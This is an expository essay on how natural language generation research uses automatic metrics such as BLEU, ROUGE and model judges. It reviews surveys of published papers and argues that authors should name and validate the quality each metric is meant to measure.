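
*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) covers 110 papers presented in 2023 at INLG, the specialist conference on text generation, and in the generation track of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 102 evaluated a text-generation system. The researchers counted 634 uses of automatic metrics under 283 different names. BLEU had the most uses, with 95, and ROUGE was second with 92, although a paper that reports ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L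 probably counts as three uses.

They also recorded why the authors had chosen each metric.

| Reason given | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 486 | 76.9% |
| Previous work used the metric | 65 | 10.3% |
| The metric correlates with human judgement | 5 | 0.8% |
| Another reason, such as measuring fluency or diversity | 76 | 12.0% |

Authors who don't explain their choice of metric may still have a reason for it. A translation researcher may think BLEU needs no explanation, and a factuality metric's name indicates its purpose. But readers of these papers usually have to guess what a ROUGE score is supposed to show. They often can't reproduce the score either, because about 63% of the papers that used BLEU or ROUGE gave no details of the software, even though Post and Grusky found differences between programs.

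In the survey, 53 papers used both automatic and human evaluation. Most of the researchers did not discuss whether the two agreed, although they had the data for a small validation study. They may have wanted people to judge something the metric does not cover, such as content, as Reiter and Belz advised. Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell, because the researchers rarely explained their choices.

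Six of the survey's researchers annotated the same four papers to test their agreement. It was only moderate, at 0.59 for the names of the metrics and 0.47 for whether a paper related metric results to human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. They did not measure agreement on the reasons papers gave. Some of their totals also imply 104 papers rather than 102. Still, it is fairly easy to judge whether a paper gives any reason, and the share without one is large.

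### Language models as survey readers

To cover more papers, Yang and colleagues used language models to read 14,171 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four conferences (ACL, EMNLP, INLG and NAACL). Three open models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper: whether it involves text generation, and whether it uses automatic metrics, model judges or human evaluation. For every yes, the models also had to supply a supporting quotation and details such as the names of the metrics. The researchers took the majority answer and had a fourth model check the merged record against the paper. They then dropped tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, whose results can be checked by running the code or comparing answers. They kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which covered 3,334 papers.

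Eleven researchers checked the method on 110 papers. Two people annotated each paper independently, and a third settled disagreements.

| Question | Agreement between two people | Agreement between the final model record and people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper generate text? | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Does it use automatic metrics? | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Does it use model judges? | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| Does it use human evaluation? | 91.8% | 90.0% |

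The models' mistakes were nearly all false positives. Many came from papers that people did not consider to be about text generation, and the later filter removed a good part of these.

Automatic metrics appeared in about 95% of the 3,334 papers. This figure includes measures such as accuracy and exact match, so it is not the share that uses BLEU or ROUGE. The share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

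A second survey, *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026), found no such fall. It searched 24,291 papers for words that suggest human evaluation, such as "annotators" or "Likert". The share with human evaluation stayed between 34% and 42% every year from 2018, with no significant trend. The survey found model judges in 224 papers from 2025, roughly one in eight by its figures. Part of the gap between the two surveys comes from the mix of papers. Translation makes up over half of the papers in this one and a quarter of those Yang and colleagues analysed, and translation researchers use human evaluation and model judges less than most. The search also misses some judges, because it counts one only when certain words appear near a model's name.

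The fall in human evaluation is small and recent. Yang and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for task, conference and use of model judges. Papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely as papers from 2020 to include human evaluation (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.00). No earlier year differed significantly from 2020.

In both surveys, model judges mostly supplemented human raters rather than replaced them. Of the papers with model judges, 64% also used human evaluation in one survey and 61% in the other. In the regression, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. Reiter (2025), in *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, calls evaluation definitely better than ten years earlier but still not where it should be.

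### Common metrics and distinctive metrics

A metric can be common in papers on a task simply because it is common everywhere. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues used a likelihood ratio:

$$LR(A \to B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B \mid \text{not } A)}$$

BLEU appears in 81.5% of the papers on translation and about 31% of the papers on other tasks, a ratio of 2.63. The ratio for COMET is 19, because hardly any papers on other tasks use it. BLEU's lower ratio is more worrying, because Reiter's 2018 review found that the evidence did not support using BLEU outside translation.

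A high ratio can also arise by chance when few papers are involved. Exact match appears in 136 of 462 question-answering papers and 90 of 2,872 others, a ratio of 9.4. Among papers with human evaluation, raters judged one type of factual accuracy in 3 of the 22 that used a coverage metric and 25 of the 1,689 that did not, a ratio of 9.2. The second ratio rests on three papers and was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of pairs they tested.

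They used the same ratio to see which metrics occur together with which quality criteria. Among dialogue papers with human evaluation, those that reported BLEU were 2.02 times as likely as the rest to have people rate fluency. In both dialogue and summarisation, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore were all associated with the same common criteria of coherence, fluency and relevance. FactCC, which was built to detect factual errors in summaries, was an exception and was associated almost exclusively with factual truth. Yang and colleagues infer that researchers choose their metrics largely independently of their criteria, taking the usual ones in both cases.

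A paper that reports BLEU and also asks raters about fluency doesn't thereby show what its researchers think BLEU measures, which may be fluency, adequacy or nothing in particular. Better evidence comes from 50 papers that two annotators read to see whether they stated what each metric was meant to measure. Of the 183 mentions of metrics, one annotator found a stated criterion for 28% and the other for 36%, and both found one for 21%. They jointly judged that only three papers (6%) gave a criterion for every metric, and with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Their agreement was also modest (kappa 0.49), which suggests that even careful readers often can't tell whether an author has named a criterion.

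Authors were least likely to name the quality they were measuring when they used the most popular metrics. They named one 12% of the time for BLEU, 11% for ROUGE and never for BERTScore or METEOR. The quality they named also varied, with different authors using BLEU to measure coherence, relevance or how much content a text keeps. Authors were clearer about specialised metrics such as Distinct, which counts different n-grams and which they used to measure diversity.

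Human evaluations can be just as vague. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination. Five did not define the term, 27 did not report agreement between annotators, and 11 papers did not make clear whether annotators had checked the text against its source, outside facts or something else. Readers cannot tell whether a metric that correlates with such ratings measures faithfulness to the source or factual correctness.

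### Model judges without a human check

Of the 679 papers that used model judges, 254 (37%) compared the judge with human ratings. Another 179 used both but reported no comparison, although in about three quarters of these, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison was possible. The remaining 246 papers had no human evaluation. Some may have relied on a judge that others had already validated, which the count would not show. Earlier validation is weaker support if the new study changes the prompt, the task or the model.

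As with fluency and coherence, judges agreed poorly with people on how useful a text is for a task. Researchers had to extract these correlations by hand because the models found only 4.3 comparisons per paper, while people found 13.9. Converting the papers from PDF had destroyed most of the tables, leaving mainly the summaries in the prose. Overall quality made up 26% of the comparisons extracted by models and 6% of those extracted by people, so the automatic survey alone would have made validation look much coarser than it was.

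### BLEU in translation papers

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, annotated by hand 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Of these papers, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 the share relying on BLEU alone was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the same decade, but 89% of these were never used in a translation paper at the main conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

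Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their scores with scores copied from earlier papers, which was rare before 2015. Significance testing peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Of the papers from those last two years, 38 (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied scores without using the standard program, ran no significance test, and compared systems that had used different data.

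Marie and colleagues describe a case from WMT's 2020 campaign in which one Japanese-to-English system led another by a statistically significant 1.1 BLEU points, but human raters ranked the other system first. That system was also slightly ahead on the character-based metric chrF. A significance test would not have prevented the wrong conclusion here, but it can detect when a large BLEU gap comes from a single sentence. When the researchers replaced one sentence of that same system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, and the test correctly showed no significant difference between the two versions.

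Counts of BLEU's use depend on which papers a survey includes. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level*, inspected 345 papers from 2020 to 2023 and again found BLEU in 98.8%, with COMET in 10.4%. They chose papers partly by searching titles for words such as "translation" and "BLEU". Yang and colleagues' lower figure of 81.5% covers papers up to 2025, including those that list translation as one task among several. Their survey used the same method for every year, and in it BLEU fell from 88.6% of translation papers in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when COMET reached 39.0%. This is fair evidence that translation researchers have begun to move away from BLEU.

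Cavalin and colleagues also found that only ten of the 341 papers that used BLEU stated how they combined sentences into one score. The usual method is to pool the n-gram counts over the test set, but one can also average the scores of single sentences. On WMT's 2023 data, pooled BLEU correlated with expert ratings at 0.43 and averaged BLEU at 0.78.

### Why the old metrics persist

Researchers keep reporting BLEU and ROUGE even for systems that reword freely. Yang and colleagues call this metric inertia and blame it partly on the datasets. Most older datasets supply a single reference text for each input, and an overlap metric is the quickest way to use it.

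Comparing results with earlier work is a better reason to report these scores. If every earlier paper on a dataset reports ROUGE, a researcher who leaves it out can't show progress over them. The checklist that Yang and colleagues propose therefore keeps the old metrics as secondary baselines. But scores copied from earlier papers often come from a different program or different data. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers also use BLEU because they feel they know what a one-point gain means.

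Reviewers add to the pressure to report BLEU. Marie and colleagues quote an ACL 2017 review that was "rather suspicious" of authors who had reported METEOR without BLEU. One review proves little about how common such demands are, but researchers do write with reviewers in mind. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 61. Of the survey's respondents, 77% said that one goal of their evaluation was to report results in a paper, and 55% ranked existing standards and practices among their top three considerations.

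Many practitioners trust the scores, so habit and pressure don't fully explain why they use them. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, half of the respondents agreed that automatic metrics are a reliable way to assess systems, and 54% thought it good practice to use as many as possible. The team recruited through its own contacts and social media, and most respondents were researchers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. The survey also predates the widespread use of language models as judges.

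Some researchers also use the scores to decide which systems people will rate. Of the respondents who used crowdworkers, 47% said they always or often did so only if a system had first done well on automatic metrics. A system that readers would like but that scores low on BLEU may therefore never be rated by people. Any later study that compares BLEU with ratings collected this way will cover only systems that had already scored well on BLEU.

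## The case for naming the target criterion

The surveys of published papers found that most authors who report a BLEU or ROUGE score don't state what quality it stands for. Several groups of researchers have proposed that anyone who reports a metric should name that quality (the target criterion), explain why the metric should reflect it, and cite evidence that the metric does so for the task and kind of system being evaluated.

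ROUGE might plausibly reflect how much content a summary covers, but that reading needs evidence, and Lin's correlations with human ratings support it only for the summarisers of his day. A researcher who tests a current language model needs human ratings of summaries like that model's.

### Separating a quality from its measurement

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists often conflate a construct with the procedure that measures it. They cite a Human Rights Watch report on Britain's benefits system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April therefore appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefits. The sum was correct, but it was not the worker's monthly wage. This mistake is hard to notice once "income"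 means whatever the program calculates. Researchers make a similar mistake when they correctly count the words a generated text shares with a reference text and treat the total as a measure of quality.

Correlation with ratings is only one kind of evidence that an interpretation of a metric's score is justified. In their critique of language models as judges, Chehbouni and colleagues list the kinds that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish, which include coverage of all relevant aspects of the construct, prediction of related outcomes, and agreement with what researchers already know. For example, a measure of how well summaries inform their readers should predict how many questions those readers can answer afterwards, and it should give a lower score when someone deletes a "not" from an accurate summary.

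Jacobs and Wallach add that some constructs have several legitimate meanings. In their view, people who argue over mathematical definitions of fairness disagree about what fairness is, which is a question of values. The same may be true of what makes a summary "good". A lawyer may want a lease summary to include every condition, while a tenant may want one plain paragraph. They could argue about which metric to use even if they agreed on every measurement. Naming the criterion would make clear what they disagree about, though it would not settle who is right.

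A name also needs an agreed definition, since papers use words such as "fluency" for different qualities. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) gives standard names and definitions for 111 qualities that researchers already evaluate with human raters or metrics. The version published at the ACL conference (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) has 114, drawn from 933 evaluation experiments.

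Belz and colleagues sort the qualities first by what an evaluator has to compare the output with.

| The output is compared with | Example of a criterion | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | fluency | readers' ratings of the text |
| the input | preservation of meaning | ratings of a paraphrase beside its original |
| target outputs (references) | similarity to target outputs | BLEU |
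| something outside the system | speed of completing a task | timing people who use the system |

They then separate countable errors, such as misspellings, from qualities such as fluency, which have no fixed point of perfection, and from features such as length, where more may be better or worse. They also separate form from content.

In this scheme, a higher BLEU score means that a system's outputs are more similar to the references. Belz and colleagues think this is unlikely to be useful for deciding which system writes better. They also reject comparison with references as a test of language quality alone, because it also depends on content.

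Belz and colleagues give the example of a program that writes highlights for an accommodation-booking site. A company might want the program that better covers "the main selling points". They break this into three requirements: the text should include the most important selling points, leave out facts that are not selling points (such as a long distance from the city centre), and express the points clearly. Overlap with a reference might reflect the first requirement. But an extra phrase about the long walk into town would lower the score no more than an extra selling point of the same length, if the reference contains neither.

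### Checklists and reporting cards

Yang and colleagues' checklist for authors to complete before publishing has two questions on this point. The first is whether the author has tied every metric to a specific criterion, as in "We use QAFactEval to measure factuality". The second is whether each metric suits its criterion mathematically, which is meant to keep authors from citing ROUGE as evidence of logical coherence or factual consistency.

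Schmidtová and colleagues advise authors to drop a metric, or move it to the appendix, if it doesn't correlate with human judgement or a specific quality. In their view, anyone who uses a metric for a purpose its designers did not intend should justify that use by argument or experiment. They also note that readers cannot know every metric in use.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is an earlier form for studies with human raters. For each of up to ten criteria, researchers record the type of quality they assess, the aspect of the text it concerns, and whether raters judge the text by itself or against something else.

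*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar form for model judges, with 45 questions on five cards. Researchers write down what they want to evaluate, how they chose and validated their criteria, and what the criteria miss. Chehbouni and colleagues want them to settle this before choosing a judge, since otherwise the judge's abilities may determine what they evaluate.

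The cards follow a scheme from political science with four levels: everything people might mean by "a good summary", the one meaning the researcher chooses, the instrument (here a judge and its prompt), and the scores. Other researchers have written similar guides for benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which developers compare language models. Chehbouni and colleagues cite one that helps designers collect evidence of validity and another for tests of AI agents.

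Evidence that such forms improve evaluations is scarce. The closest thing to an experiment is the study of hallucination labels, in which Valjakka and colleagues changed the criterion in a judge's prompt from faithfulness to the reference to factual correctness. They tried seven judges on answers from three models. Agreement with the human annotator, who had judged factual correctness, rose in 19 of the 21 combinations and fell in the other two, both of which used the small model Llama-3-8B as the judge.

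Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors state which of the two qualities their labels target, explain the difference in the prompt, and check the labels against a small human-labelled set. The people who label that set must apply the intended criterion, because raters could agree perfectly about faithfulness to the reference without establishing whether any answer is true.

### One claim, rewritten

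The numbers in this example are fictitious. A paper might say:

> Our model improves ROUGE-L from 0.41 to 0.44, so its summaries are better.

With a named criterion, evidence and a limit, the claim could read:

> Our model's summaries cover more of the reference summaries' content. On 1,000 news articles, ROUGE-L rose from 0.41 to 0.44. Two editors rated coverage on a five-point scale for 200 of the articles, without knowing which system had written which summary. They gave our model 0.3 points more on average (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5). The difference in ROUGE-L between the two summaries of an article correlated at 0.45 with the difference in ratings. We did not test whether the summaries are faithful to the articles or easier to read.

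A reader can now check the claim, because ratings of coverage could have contradicted it. The correlation was measured on the two systems being compared, so the authors don't have to assume that a result from older summarisers still holds. The editors' ratings are the main evidence. ROUGE-L accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rated differences (the correlation is 0.45, and 0.45² is 0.20), so the rise in ROUGE-L would be weak evidence on its own.

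If the authors had wanted to claim accuracy, naming that criterion would have led them to take another measurement. Suppose readers checked 200 summaries from each system against the articles and found unsupported claims in 24 of the new model's summaries and 22 of the old model's. The authors would then have to report that ROUGE-L rose but they found no improvement in faithfulness.

Authors without ratings can still make an accurate claim, such as "our model's summaries are closer in wording to the references".

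### A name is not evidence

Naming the target criterion helps even when the author's claim is wrong, because a reviewer can check it against evidence, whereas a claim that a system is "better" is too vague to refute. If an author writes "We use ROUGE-L to measure factual accuracy", a reviewer can reject the claim because ROUGE barely tracked factual errors in the news summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues studied.

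Authors could also choose the criterion after seeing the results. If a new summariser gains on ROUGE and loses on a factuality metric, they may be tempted to claim that coverage was always the goal. Readers cannot detect this unless the authors recorded their criterion beforehand.

One metric may also capture only part of a criterion. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) reviewed 122 studies that evaluated chatbots for tasks such as customer service. The studies used a wide variety of constructs and methods, and researchers did not always report clearly how they had turned a construct into something measurable. Braggaar and colleagues point out that several measures can each capture a different part of a construct and together still miss some of it. An author could therefore name the right criterion, report several relevant metrics and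 still miss a fault that users care about.

### Qualities that raters cannot separate

Precise names are of little use if raters can't tell the named qualities apart. The experts who rated Fabbri and colleagues' summaries hardly distinguished coherence from relevance, and QCET draws finer distinctions. For example, it separates understandability (whether readers can understand a text) from clarity (whether they can understand it easily). Belz and colleagues derived QCET from evaluations that researchers had reported, so it records distinctions that researchers draw, which raters may not be able to apply.

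To test how well the QCET taxonomy fits the literature, Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the criteria from their survey into its categories. Two people checked 155 of the assignments and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. The team had to add six criteria that the taxonomy lacked. The result suggests that one vocabulary can cover most of what papers report, but it doesn't show that raters can distinguish the categories.

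Researchers can deal with this by naming a quality only as specifically as their ratings support. Most of the broader headings in QCET also serve as criteria, so they don't have to choose the narrowest one. If raters cannot separate coherence from relevance, researchers can report a combined criterion and explain why. The experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study did separate coherence from consistency with the article, so the more specific names are justified for that pair.

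### One number for ranking

Choosing one system requires a ranking, and a single general score provides one. General quality may even be easier to measure than its parts. In the comparisons that Yang and colleagues collected, scores from model judges agreed more closely with human ratings on overall quality than on fluency or coherence.

Any general score weights its parts, whether or not anyone chose the weights. Suppose one summariser scores 80 for coverage and 60 for faithfulness, and another scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, the first leads by 70 to 67.5. If faithfulness counts for more than 60% of the total, the second leads. Authors who publish both scores let a hospital and a sports website apply different weights.

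Overall quality can be a legitimate target criterion if researchers asked raters to judge it. The score then supports a claim about what people prefer, but not about accuracy, because factual errors lowered overall ratings in Hosking and colleagues' study much less than refusals did.

### The cost of validation and the value of old scores

In Schmidtová and colleagues' survey, papers with automatic metrics used them more than six times on average. Few teams have the resources to validate every metric again for each task. Authors can reduce this work by reporting fewer metrics, and many have already collected human ratings that they never compare with their metric scores. For model judges, Yang and colleagues recommend using a public collection of ratings if one covers the criterion, and otherwise annotating a subset of outputs.

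A small subset gives only a rough estimate of how well a metric correlates with ratings. If the correlation is 0.4 on 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55. That is enough to rule out a useless metric, but not to choose between two moderately good ones. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that the trial sample for a model judge should mix random cases with difficult ones, such as summaries that barely shorten their source.

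Validation remains expensive where few people can judge the texts, as with specialist medical reports or translations into languages with few speakers. Authors who cannot afford it can still limit their claims.

Old scores are useful for comparison, and researchers can still report them when they name the criterion. A table can include a ROUGE column labelled as similarity to the references. Papers often omit software details, which weakens the comparison. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that authors publish their systems' outputs so that later researchers can score them with newer metrics. If nobody kept an old system's outputs, its published score may be the only basis for comparison.

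### Other remedies

Some remedies change the metrics or their role instead of how authors report them. Yang and colleagues want authors to name their criteria, but in their checklist they also tell authors to supplement or replace BLEU and ROUGE with metrics such as BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT, which reward similar meaning rather than identical wording.

Newer metrics have often agreed better with human ratings, but not always, as WMT's 2025 campaign showed. Switching to a newer metric also does not make authors name the target criterion, since they can cite COMET for unspecified "quality" as easily as BLEU.

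Another remedy, which Reiter's 2018 review supports, is to use BLEU only as a diagnostic tool for translation systems. That does not settle what a paper's main evidence should be. Researchers would also still need some idea of what a change in the score means, because a fall in BLEU may come from lost content, a freer style or a different tokeniser.

Gao and colleagues call their method of combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores prediction-powered evaluation. It avoids the question of whether the metric is valid. The saving depends on the metric and on how many texts people have rated. Suppose people have rated both systems on $L$ texts, the metric has also scored $U$ others, and $r$ is the correlation between the human and metric differences. With the best weighting, the variance of the combined estimate, relative to that from the ratings alone, is

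$$\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{combined}}}{\text{Var}_{\text{ratings}}} = 1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\, r^2$$

In the rewritten claim, $L$ is 200, $U$ is 800 and $r$ is 0.45, which gives 0.84. With ROUGE-L, the 200 rated articles are as informative as about 239 without it. The sign of $r$ doesn't matter, so a metric that correlates negatively with the ratings can also help.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT data in which people had rated every segment, so they knew the true difference between two systems. For each setting, they made 1,000 draws of 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 treated as unrated. With GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, 95% confidence intervals based on the metric alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the metric with human ratings contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings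 alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than the learned metric MetricX did.

The saving is greatest when people rate both systems on the same segments. Rating different segments for each system would have raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With few ratings, the usual significance test can indicate differences that don't exist, so Gao and colleagues offer another test for small samples. Their experiments cover only translation, and they don't model disagreement between annotators.

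The method estimates the difference in human ratings, so it measures whatever the ratings measure. If the editors in the rewritten claim judged coverage, the estimate is about coverage. If they had also let polished prose influence their marks, the method would give a more precise estimate of a mixture of coverage and polish.
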